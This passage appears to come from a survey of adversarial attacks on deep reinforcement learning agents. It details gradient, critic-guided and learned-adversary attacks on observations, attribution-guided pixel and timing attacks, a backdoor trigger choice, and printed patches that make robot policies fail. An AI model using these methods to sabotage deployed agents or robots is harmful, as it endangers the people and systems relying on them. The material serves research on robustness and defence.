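Suppose that the true observation is $s$ but the policy receives $\tilde s$. The policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|\tilde s)$, while the consequences of $a$ depend on the real situation. If the attack lasts for this step only, the expected return is

$$h(\tilde s) = \sum_a \pi(a|\tilde s)\, Q(s,a).$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\tilde s$. Differentiating at $\tilde s = s$ gives the return-weighted gradient:

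$$\nabla_{\tilde s} h \,\big|_{\tilde s = s} = \sum_a Q(s,a)\, \nabla_s \pi(a|s).$$

The return-weighted gradient has the same form as the policy gradient, but the derivative is taken with respect to the observation instead of the weights. A program can compute it in one backward pass by treating the $Q$-values as constants. Because the action probabilities always sum to 1, their gradients sum to zero, so replacing $Q(s,a)$ with the advantage $A(s,a)$ doesn't change the result. If all actions are equally good, the return-weighted gradient is zero, however strongly the policy reacts to the input.

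A small example shows how far this can depart from ordinary sensitivity. A policy has three actions, and two features of the observation, X and Y, change their probabilities at these rates:

| Action | $Q$ | Change in probability per unit of X | Change in probability per unit of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −90 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient norm | | 1.414 | 0.122 |
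| Return-weighted gradient | | 0 | −10 |

The policy's gradient norm is about 11.5 times larger for X than for Y, but changing X only shifts probability between two equally good actions. Raising Y by 0.1 makes action 3, which is disastrous, only one percentage point more likely, yet this lowers the expected return by 1.

An attacker who wants the largest Euclidean change in the probabilities under an $\ell_2$ budget would perturb only X and do no damage. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attacker can change both features, but raising Y and lowering Y shift the probabilities by the same distance, so the attacker is as likely to help the agent as to harm it. A saliency map built from total changes in probability would have the same bias. It would correctly show X as the feature that moves the policy most, but would be a poor guide to which feature needs protection.

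Integrated gradients of $h$ from the clean observation to the attacked one divide the change in expected return among the features, just as integrated gradients of the margin divide the change in the margin.

If a policy is already optimal without attack, the return-weighted gradient is zero at the clean observation, because no misreading can raise the return and the clean observation is therefore a maximum of $h$. A well-trained policy is close to optimal, so an attacker may need a random first step, or several steps, before the gradient gives a useful direction. Alternatively, the attacker can pick a low-return action and follow the gradient of its margin over the other actions.

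### The gradient of the value estimate

Many agents learn an estimate of $V$, so its gradient is easy to compute. It contains an extra term:

$$\nabla_s V(s) = \sum_a Q(s,a)\, \nabla_s \pi(a|s) + \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \nabla_s Q(s,a).$$

The second sum measures how each action's expected return would change if the world itself were different. An attack on the observation does not change the world, so this sum does not apply.

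The error can even reverse the direction of the attack. On a clear road, an attacker who wants to lower a car's $V$ shows it an obstacle, and the car brakes, which does little harm. When there is a real obstacle ahead, the damaging attack is to hide it, but the car then observes an empty road, which has a high $V$.

The full gradient of $V$ is appropriate when the attacker can change the situation, because the agent then actually faces the lower-value situation. *Environment Attack based on the Critic Network*, a method from *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), follows this gradient downwards to put an agent into difficult situations during training.

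### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

So far the attack has lasted for one step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the standard formal account of an attack that continues throughout an episode. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. They add an adversary $\nu$, which replaces each state $s$ with an observation $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, typically everything within $\epsilon$ of $s$. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, and the environment continues from $s$. The value under attack satisfies

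$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|\nu(s))\, \tilde Q(s,a),$$

where $\tilde Q$ is the expected return when the attack also continues in later steps. This is $h$ again with $\tilde Q$ in place of $Q$, so an attacker who plans for the whole episode needs the return-weighted gradient with $\tilde Q$ as the weights.

For a fixed policy, a strongest adversary always exists, and it can be deterministic. Finding the best policy against such adversaries is harder, as a three-state example from the same paper shows. The states form a ring, and in each one the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1, and 1 for staying in state 2 or state 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any of the three states. Without an attack, the best policy is to leave state 1 and then stay put, which is worth 100 from anywhere. The strongest adversary changes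 the picture:

| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy that was best without attack now earns nothing, because the adversary shows it state 2 when it should move and state 1 when it should stay. The coin-tossing policy ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot influence it.

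An optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must always stay, whatever it observes. The only policy that does this earns 0 from state 1, where the coin-tosser earns 50, so no policy is optimal. This proof covers stationary Markov policies, which apply the same rule at every step and use only the current observation. One can still rank these policies by their average value over a distribution of starting states, but the ranking depends on the distribution.

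Memory can help an agent withstand false observations. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and avoid traps. Its policy is a table with no neural network, and it plays perfectly until an adversary reports neighbouring cells in place of the true one. The agent then repeatedly walks into a trap. A controller with eight memory states, computed for that particular adversary, almost eliminates the damage.

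The grid example matters for anyone who relies on input gradients because it uses a table, which has no input gradients. Some of an agent's fragility comes from the route it has chosen. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is better when the agent can see clearly, but the wide one is better in fog. A policy could react smoothly to every small change in its input and still choose the narrow bridge in fog.

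Zhang and colleagues (2020) also proved a limit on the damage. The loss of value is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D$ is the largest change in the action distribution that the adversary can cause, measured by total variation distance (the most that the probability of any set of actions can change). The bound runs in one direction only: small changes in the distribution guarantee a limited loss, while large changes guarantee nothing. It is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $D$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$, although no two policies can differ in value by more than $200\,R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only when $D$ is below about 1%. It motivates a training penalty on changes in the policy, and also the first of the attacks below.

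### Attacks that treat each step separately

The maximal action difference attack, MAD, also comes from the 2020 paper. It looks for the observation within the budget that changes the action distribution most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For continuous actions, a policy usually outputs the mean $\mu(s)$ of a bell-shaped distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. If $\Sigma$ is the same for all observations, the attack maximises

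$$\big(\mu(s) - \mu(\tilde s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\tilde s)\big).$$

This quantity reaches its minimum of zero at $\tilde s = s$, so its gradient there is zero. The attack therefore adds random noise to its gradient steps to leave this point. It needs no value estimate, which makes it easy to run on any policy, but it doesn't account for which actions reduce the return. Close to $s$, a perturbation $\eta$ and its opposite $-\eta$ give the quantity nearly the same value.

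The KL divergence gives extra weight to rare actions, which reduces the bias in the three-action example but does not remove it. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, X counts about 6 times as much as Y, compared with 11.5 times under Euclidean distance.

Critic-guided attacks bring in the return. A critic is a network that estimates $Q$ or $V$, usually trained alongside the policy. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the attack of Huang and colleagues makes the best action less likely, which may only make the second-best more likely. They instead raise the probability of the action with the lowest $Q$. Their attack has three steps:

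1. Compute the gradient of $-\log \pi(a_w|s)$, where $a_w$ is the worst action, and scale it to unit length.
2. Try several random distances along the downhill direction and run the policy on each resulting observation.
3. Keep the observation that leads to the action with the lowest $Q$ at the true state.

On two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, this attack lowered the reward more than the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues did. So did a gradient-free version that tried random perturbations and kept the worst one. The success of random search fits the dimension argument, because the tasks have only four and two inputs, respectively, which leaves little space to search.

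For continuous actions, Pattanaik and colleagues followed the gradient of $Q(s,\mu(s))$, where $\mu(s)$ is the action that a deterministic policy takes. By the chain rule, this gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \mu}\,\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial s}.$$

The first part repeats the error in the gradient of $V$, since it treats the world as if it had changed. The later selection step reduces the effect of this error because it evaluates candidates at the true state. Zhang and colleagues (2020) dropped the first part from the gradient by keeping $Q$ at the true state throughout, and the corrected attack succeeded more often.

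PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method) trains a critic for $V$ but not for $Q$, so the 2020 paper adapted the critic attack to search for an observation with low $V$. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, the average reward was 5,271 without an attack, 5,495 with this attack and 1,140 with MAD. An evaluation that used only the critic attack would have wrongly rated this policy as robust.

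Robust Sarsa, from the same paper, estimates the missing $Q$. The attacker watches the fixed policy act and trains a new critic using Sarsa, a method that learns from each action, its reward and the action that follows. The training loss also penalises the critic if a small change in the action changes its estimate a great deal. Without this penalty, the critic can wrongly give some actions very low values, and the gradient leads the attacker to them. The penalty strengthened the attack on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the reward fell to 779 with the robust critic and 2,757 with an ordinary Sarsa critic. It weakened the attack on Humanoid, where the reward was 1,036 with the robust critic and 716 with the ordinary one.

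Walker2d, a two-legged robot, is the clearest case of an attack changing actions with little loss of reward. The agent in the 2020 paper averaged a reward of 4,620 without an attack, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under robust Sarsa, with the same budget for both attacks. MAD searches for the largest change in action, but it reduced this agent's reward by only about 3%. Another agent trained on the same task lost about a third of its reward under MAD, so the loss depends on the policy as well as the task.

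### Steering an agent towards trouble

Robust Sarsa uses the $Q$-values of a policy that nobody attacks afterwards. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, shows what this leaves out. The total loss from an attack is

$$V(s_0) - \tilde V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( V(s_t) - \sum_a \pi(a|\nu(s_t))\, Q(s_t,a) \Big)\right],$$

where $s_t$ are the states that the agent visits under attack. Each bracket is the loss from a single misreading. An attacker can raise the total by making each bracket larger, or by leading the agent to states where large losses are possible. Treating each step separately covers only the first.

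In the three-action example, suppose that action 2 takes the agent along a cliff edge. Without an attack, the agent walks the edge safely, so $Q$ for action 2 is still 10. Under continued attack it would fall, so $\tilde Q$ is $(10, -90, -90)$. Using $\tilde Q$ as the weights raises the return-weighted gradient of X from 0 to 100 and changes that of Y from −10 to −5. The policy and its input gradients are unchanged, but X is now the more dangerous feature because of what the attacker can do later.

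Zhang and colleagues (2021) use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to plan perturbations over many steps. The victim and its original environment together form the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is a perturbation, clipped to the budget, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. This attack, which later papers call SA-RL, requires running the victim many times but doesn't need its gradients or weights.

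For a regularised version of this problem, Nakanishi and colleagues show that the attacker's own action-value for displaying $\tilde s$ at state $s$ is $-\sum_a \pi(a|\tilde s)\,Q(s,a)$, with $Q$ measured under the attack. Its derivative with respect to $\tilde s$ is the negative of the return-weighted gradient. An attacker with a good estimate of that $Q$ and access to the policy can therefore compute directly what SA-RL has to learn by trial and error.

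SA-RL becomes impractical when observations are large, because the attacker has to learn to output one number for every input, which means 28,224 numbers for an Atari agent. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the work in two. Their attack, PA-AD, runs as follows at each step:

1. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, sees the state and chooses how the victim's behaviour should change. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the director simply names the action it should take instead.
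2. An "actor", which involves no learning, uses the victim's input gradients to find an observation within the budget that pushes the policy as far as possible that way. For a named action, it maximises that action's margin over all the others.
3. The victim acts on this observation, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward.

The director chooses the action that would do most harm in the long term, and the attack uses the input gradient to work out how to induce it. In Atari the director chooses among at most 18 actions.

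Sun and colleagues prove that dividing the attack between director and actor does not weaken it, assuming the actor solves its problem exactly. At any one state, if shifting the action probabilities part of the way in some direction lowers the value, shifting them further in that direction cannot raise it again. At least one strongest attack therefore pushes as far as the budget allows, so the director only has to find the direction. In practice, the actor uses gradient steps to approximate the solution, so it could miss a damaging perturbation if the victim's gradients are misleading.

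A DQN agent playing Pong scored an average of 21 without an attack. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.0002, PA-AD, the planned attack, lowered the average to −21. The attack of Huang and colleagues lowered it to −10, the worst-action attack of Pattanaik and colleagues to 14, and MAD to 15. SA-RL, trained for as many steps as PA-AD, lowered it only to 20. On Seaquest, PA-AD was only slightly ahead, leaving the agent with 2,304 points compared with 2,337 under a version of the Huang attack with momentum.

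In most of these Atari games, attacks that pushed the agent towards the worst action did less damage than attacks that pushed it away from the best one. This is probably because such small perturbations often couldn't make the agent choose the worst action, and a failed attempt may leave its action unchanged.

### How much damage do step-by-step attacks miss?

Sun et al. and Zhang et al. (2021) attacked the same PPO agents on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with the same $\ell_\infty$ budgets, so their results can be compared directly. Each figure is the average reward over 50 episodes.

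| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 11 | 17 | 17 | 111 |
| Budget $\epsilon$ | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No attack | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Critic attack | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
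| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

On each task, MAD caused between 44% and 68% of the drop in reward caused by the strongest attack, and Robust Sarsa caused between 66% and 85%. Someone who tested the Ant agent with MAD alone would conclude that it keeps about 30% of its reward in the worst case, but an attacker can drive the reward far below zero. The critic attack did less damage than random noise on two of the four tasks.

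The negative rewards reflect agents moving backwards rather than just stopping. These robots earn reward for moving forward, so one that stops scores near zero. Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed that robust Sarsa made the Ant and HalfCheetah agents stop, while SA-RL made them move backwards.

PA-AD's advantage over SA-RL is largest on Ant, the task with the most inputs, but SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah. The comparison slightly favours robust Sarsa and SA-RL over the simpler attacks, because the 2021 paper reports the lowest reward from many settings for these two. All the rewards vary considerably between episodes, with a standard deviation of 872 for PA-AD on Ant. The strongest attack in the table gives only an upper limit on the worst-case reward, since a better attacker might lower the reward further.

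### Attacks on the whole action distribution

*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) refines the step-by-step attacks, starting from a weakness in how PGD is usually applied to continuous actions. The attacker samples one action from the policy at the clean observation and one at the perturbed observation, then follows the gradient of the squared difference between them. A single sample is noisy, and a policy with several good actions can respond to the perturbation by switching to another good action.

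Their attack, DAPGD, runs PGD on a distance between the two full distributions, the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$-\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a|\tilde s)\,\pi(a|s)}\; da.$$

The Bhattacharyya distance is zero when the distributions coincide and grows as they overlap less. For Gaussian distributions with the same fixed covariance, it equals one eighth of the expression that MAD maximises, so the two attacks have the same objective. They can differ only if the spread of the actions also depends on the observation. Duan and colleagues did find that the Bhattacharyya distance lowered reward more than the KL divergence on the one task where they compared them.

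They tested DAPGD on three simulated driving tasks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1:

| Task | No attack | Strongest of seven other attacks | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.04 | 20.34 | 19.97 |
| Circle | 42.14 | 33.75 | 33.35 |
| Button | 9.15 | 6.55 | 5.38 |

On average, DAPGD caused an 18.67% larger drop in reward than the best competing attack. Most of that average comes from Button, where the drop was about 45% larger, compared with 7% on Goal and 5% on Circle. The seven competitors were all variants of FGSM and PGD, so the results do not show how DAPGD compares with robust Sarsa or a learned adversary. Like MAD, DAPGD does not use reward, and on the three-action example it could use its budget on X.

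### Reward-preserving attacks

The strongest attack can be too strong for training, because the agent may never earn any reward to learn from. An attack budget that is harmless in most places can also make the task impossible in a few. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent in open country can lose nearly all its sensory information and recover, but an agent on the bridge would fall.

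They therefore set the strength of the attack separately for each situation. Let $Q^*$ be the best achievable return without an attack, $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable return under the worst attack allowed, and $Q^*_\xi$ the best achievable return under a particular attack $\xi$. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving at $(s,a)$ if

$$Q^*_\xi(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

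If the best return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, an attack with $\alpha = 0.3$ must leave a return of at least 44 achievable. The definition covers attacks on both observations and the environment's dynamics.

Schott and colleagues choose the direction and size of each perturbation separately. One component supplies the direction, which could come from an input gradient. The other sets the size, using a critic that takes the perturbation's size as an extra input and estimates the return that would remain. The same gradient can therefore lead to a large perturbation in open country and a small one on the bridge.

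The guarantee applies to a policy that has adapted to the attack, and the current victim may do much worse. For example, an attack that adds the same constant to every sensor reading preserves the full reward by this definition, because an adapted policy could subtract the constant, but a policy trained without this shift might fail completely.

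## Can attributions show an attacker which inputs and moments to disturb?

Most of the attacks described so far change every input a little at every step. An attacker who can change only a few inputs, or act at only a few moments, has to choose which ones, and can use an attribution to rank them.

### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) adapts an explanation method to attack image classifiers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) described it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They took the saliency map, until then a tool for visualisation, and redefined its scores to rank features by their usefulness to an attacker.

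The attack starts from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output $f_j$ with respect to every input $s_i$. If the attacker wants output $t$ to win and can raise input values, the score of feature $i$ is

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial f_t}{\partial s_i} < 0 \text{ or } \sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial f_j}{\partial s_i} > 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial f_t}{\partial s_i} \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial f_j}{\partial s_i} \right| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

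A feature scores highly if increasing it raises the target output and lowers the sum of the other outputs. A second formula, with the signs reversed, ranks features to decrease. The attacker changes the top-scoring feature by a fixed amount, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the target output is the largest or the number of changed features reaches a limit.

If the outputs are probabilities, the formula simplifies. Probabilities sum to 1, so the derivatives of the other outputs sum to minus the target's derivative, and the score is the square of the target's derivative wherever that derivative is positive. JSMA then picks the same feature as a plain gradient map of the target probability, once features with negative derivatives are removed. With logits or $Q$-values, one factor in the formula does not generally determine the other.

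This search is greedy because it takes the feature that looks best at each step and never undoes an earlier choice. It suits an $\ell_0$ budget because it finds the best set when the margin is linear and all features have equal room to move. In a deep network, the derivatives shift after each change, so the greedy set may not be the best. However, checking every set is impractical, because an image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 15.6 billion sets of four pixels.

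Greedy search can also miss features that only work together. Papernot and colleagues faced a version of this problem because very few single pixels met both sign conditions, so they ranked pairs of pixels, in which one pixel could make up for a small flaw in the other. On handwritten digits, their attack produced a chosen wrong label in 97.1% of attempts and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

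Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, applied JSMA to a DQN learning Pong. At regular intervals during training, they took 100 random observations from the agent's memory and tried to induce a randomly chosen action other than the preferred one. JSMA succeeded every time. With a fixed perturbation limit, FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations as training went on. JSMA can keep adding pixels after a failed step, while FGSM has only one step, so this difference doesn't show that saliency chooses better perturbations.

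More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods also affected a second network. This was an easier test of transfer than Huang and colleagues' test with different algorithms, because the second network had a similar architecture and learned from the same stored experience.

Behzadan and Munir then used the transfer to interfere with the victim's learning. They trained one DQN to lose at Pong and another to imitate the victim. At each observation, the losing network chose an action, and JSMA computed a perturbation that made the imitating network choose that action too. The victim, which was still learning, received the perturbed observation. Its reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed agent, and it kept losing. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses attribution during training. It uses Shapley values (a feature's average contribution over all combinations with other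 features) to choose which input should carry the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden response that the attacker plants in the policy.

### How few pixels are enough

JSMA needs the gradients of the victim or of a substitute. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) showed in *Minimalistic Attacks* that an attacker can find a handful of damaging pixels without gradients. They attacked agents trained on six Atari games with four algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR, a relative of A2C). The attack used only the agents' observations and action probabilities.

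Their attack searches for pixel positions and values that maximise

$$\max_{a' \neq a} \pi(a'|s+\eta) - \pi(a|s+\eta),$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy would choose without the attack. This is the action margin with its sign reversed, measured in probabilities, so a positive value means that the action has flipped. A genetic algorithm does the searching: it keeps the best of ten candidate perturbations, recombines and mutates them, and stops at the first success or after 400 trials.

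The attacks changed only frames where the policy was more confident than average. In Breakout, changing one pixel (about 0.01% of the frame) per attacked frame cut the reward by more than half for all four algorithms. Changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's score on Qbert from 10,000 points to zero, and in most of the games, changing four or fewer defeated the agents almost completely.

Scoring a pixel by how much altering it lowers the margin is a perturbation-based attribution. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues uses a neutral alteration, whereas the attacker picks the most harmful one. A single frame has about 1.8 million combinations of position and brightness, and the search tries at most 400, so harmful pixels must be fairly common or easy to approach step by step. They also persist over time. Starting from the pixels that worked on the previous attacked frame made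 the search much faster, and sometimes those pixels worked again unchanged.

Qu and colleagues did not compare their search with a gradient ranking, so we don't know whether a saliency map would have picked the same pixels. It might not have, because derivatives poorly predict the effects of such large changes.

### Choosing the moment

An attribution can also score time steps. A step's score would ideally be the return that the agent loses if attacked at that step, which depends on the $Q$-values of the actions that the attacker can induce. Three early papers used simpler scores that an attacker can calculate from the victim's outputs without a gradient.

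Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the gap between the most and least probable actions:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s).$$

For a DQN, the attack first passes the $Q$-values through a softmax. When the gap $c(s)$ exceeds a threshold, the attack perturbs the frame to make the agent take its least preferred action. In Pong, the gap is large when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle and small when the ball is far away. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them.

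Qu and colleagues used the entropy of the action probabilities, which is low when the policy is confident, to choose when to attack. Their smallest attack selected both pixels and frames. Changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535, about 1%, reduced a DQN agent's Breakout reward from 224 to 13.7. A game of Breakout has five lives, so six frames allow roughly one well-timed mistake per life. Attacking 27 frames also removed much of the reward of an agent trained with PPO.

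*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* instead used the value estimate to choose when to attack. The attacker injected an FGSM perturbation into a Pong frame only when $V$ was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This took about 120 injections per episode and was much more effective than perturbing every tenth frame, which took 125 injections and did little harm.

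A state can have a high value even when the next action doesn't matter. The table gives three invented moments in Pong, in each of which the agent has two actions and takes the better one.

| Moment | $Q$ for the two actions | $V$ | $c(s)$ | Return lost by a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball about to reach the agent's paddle | 0.8 and −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.8 |
| Ball in mid-court | 0.5 and 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
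| Ball already past the opponent | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker guided by $V$ would attack first when the point is already won. The gap $c(s)$ ranks these moments correctly because it compares actions, but its size depends on the scale of the $Q$-values. If the Seaquest agent had only its two best actions, whose $Q$-values differ by 0.04, they would get probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, even in a game where 0.04 was a large loss. Qu and colleagues found that a given entropy threshold selected far fewer frames for DQN than for the other algorithms, and suspected this kind of effect. For a policy trained to output probabilities, $c(s)$ measures confidence, which is only a proxy for how much reward a mistake would lose.

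Choosing confident moments also has a price: the margin is usually large then, so the action is harder to flip.

The comparison with blind timing in Pong also has a weakness, because part of the advantage could come from attacking several frames in a row. The value estimate tends to change gradually, so frames above the threshold probably come in runs, whereas the blind attack hit isolated frames and gave the agent nine clean ones to recover. A fairer control would attack runs of the same length at random times. In the same experiments, recomputing the perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between was as effective as computing a new one for every frame.

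### An opponent trained with explanations

In a game between two agents, an attacker can influence the victim's observation by moving. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used gradient-based explanations to train such an attacker. The attacker never edits the victim's input. The victim observes the attacker's position correctly, and that position affects what happens next.

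Unlike the other attackers in this section, this one can change only the features that describe its own agent, and only to values that the agent can reach by moving. The calculation should now include the value-gradient term that an observation attack has to leave out, which measures how the returns change with the world itself.

Wu and colleagues trained the opponent with PPO and added a second objective: change the victim's next action as much as possible while changing its observation as little as possible. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second objective counts at each step. To compute it, the attacker trains a network $F$ to imitate the victim and takes the gradient of its output with respect to the observation $s$. Then

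$$I = \big\lVert F(s) - F(s \odot \tilde g \odot M) \big\rVert_\infty, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+I},$$

where $\tilde g$ holds the normalised gradient scores, $M$ keeps only the features that describe the opponent, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the remaining features alone nearly reproduce the victim's action, $I$ is small and $\lambda$ is large. The attribution thus mainly selects moments, namely those when the victim is responding to its opponent.

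The main test was a simulated contest in which one humanoid robot runs for a line and the other, controlled by the attacker, tries to block it.

| Weight on the second objective | Blocker's approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| From the plain gradient, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad | 60% |
| Constant (three values tried) | 50% |
| From random explanation scores | 40% |

PPO without the second objective also won about 50%. The random scores show that the gain does not come merely from varying the weight over time. But random weights may have disrupted training, so the comparison with a constant weight gives a better estimate of the gain. All three attribution methods did equally well, perhaps because the calculation reduces each map to a single number and loses most of the differences between the maps.

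In a simulated game of table tennis, the full method won every game, while plain PPO won 90%. It also learned faster, reaching a 50% win rate in the blocking contest after 11 million training steps instead of 20 million. When Wu and colleagues retrained the victim against the new opponent, it learned to win but lost its ability to beat ordinary opponents.

### Attention maps and patches on robot policies

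Recent work applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so attacks on them are evidence about robot policies but not about reinforcement learning. The typical attack places a visible patch, such as a printed square, in the robot's view. The attacker can choose any colours inside the patch, but its area is limited.

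Such models are built on transformers, which contain attention layers. For each word $z$ of the instruction, an attention layer computes a weighted average

$$\sum_j A_{zj} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ encodes part $j$ of the input and the attention weights $A_{zj}$ are never negative and sum to 1. A map of these weights over the image looks like a saliency map, but it is not a gradient. The input gradient also depends on how $v_j$ responds to the pixels, how the weights shift and what later layers do with the result. A region can therefore have a large attention weight and hardly affect the action. Attention weights also have no harmful or helpful direction, so they can suggest where to put a patch but not what to print on it.

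Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, divided the work in this way. They placed the patch on the compact region with the most attention from the instruction's words, then used gradients to design its contents. The attacker could use only the opening frames of each task. With 30 frames, four versions of the model OpenVLA failed at these rates on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of object-handling tasks:

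| Group of tasks | Best of three earlier patch attacks | Attention-placed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| Object | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Goal | 59.5% | 72.8% |
| Long | 57.2% | 86.6% |

The rates include any episodes that the robot would have failed even without a patch. On a real robot arm, a printed patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

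The attacks differ in patch design as well as placement, so the gap between the columns does not measure the effect of placement alone. Wang, Han and colleagues therefore compared attention-based with random placement on the ten Goal tasks, keeping everything else fixed, and the failure rate was consistently higher with attention-based placement. So placement matters, but random placement is a weak baseline, and any rule that puts the patch near the relevant objects might do as well as attention. The researchers left stronger alternatives, which would include gradient maps, to future work. They also describe attention as a proxy rather than a causal explanation of the model's decisions.

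Other attacks do not use attention maps. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a single patch optimised over random placements, so it does not depend on one location. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, put the patch beneath an object that the instruction mentions. They tested this rule by moving the same patch to three fixed places on the tabletop. The table gives success rates over 400 episodes for one of their two patches. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which also predict how the scene will change.

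| Policy | No patch | Random pattern, near object | Designed patch, most damaging fixed place | Designed patch, near object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 76.0% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 75.3% | 49.3% |
| π₀ | 93.0% | 76.3% | 50.0% | 24.3% |

Placing the designed patch near the object lowered success by 26 to 41 percentage points more than placing it at the most damaging fixed location. Some of this difference may arise because Liu and colleagues optimised the patch beneath objects and never at the fixed locations. The random pattern alone lowered success by 7 to 33 points, so a fair test of a printed patch on a real robot needs a control with a meaningless pattern of the same size.

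In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues shifted the same patch from the first object to the second. The five policies then completed only 10 of 300 episodes, but in 87% of the failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore choose which part of the task to disrupt without attribution, by reading the instruction and finding the object.

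## Do robust policies have clearer and more reliable attributions?

An attacker can test a saliency map by perturbing the pixels it highlights and seeing whether the agent plays worse. Using the same map to explain what the agent has learned requires a different test, which researchers have seldom run.

### Claims that researchers base on saliency maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed what the agent had learned. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence, and none of these was among the 21 claims based on gradient maps. Some claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

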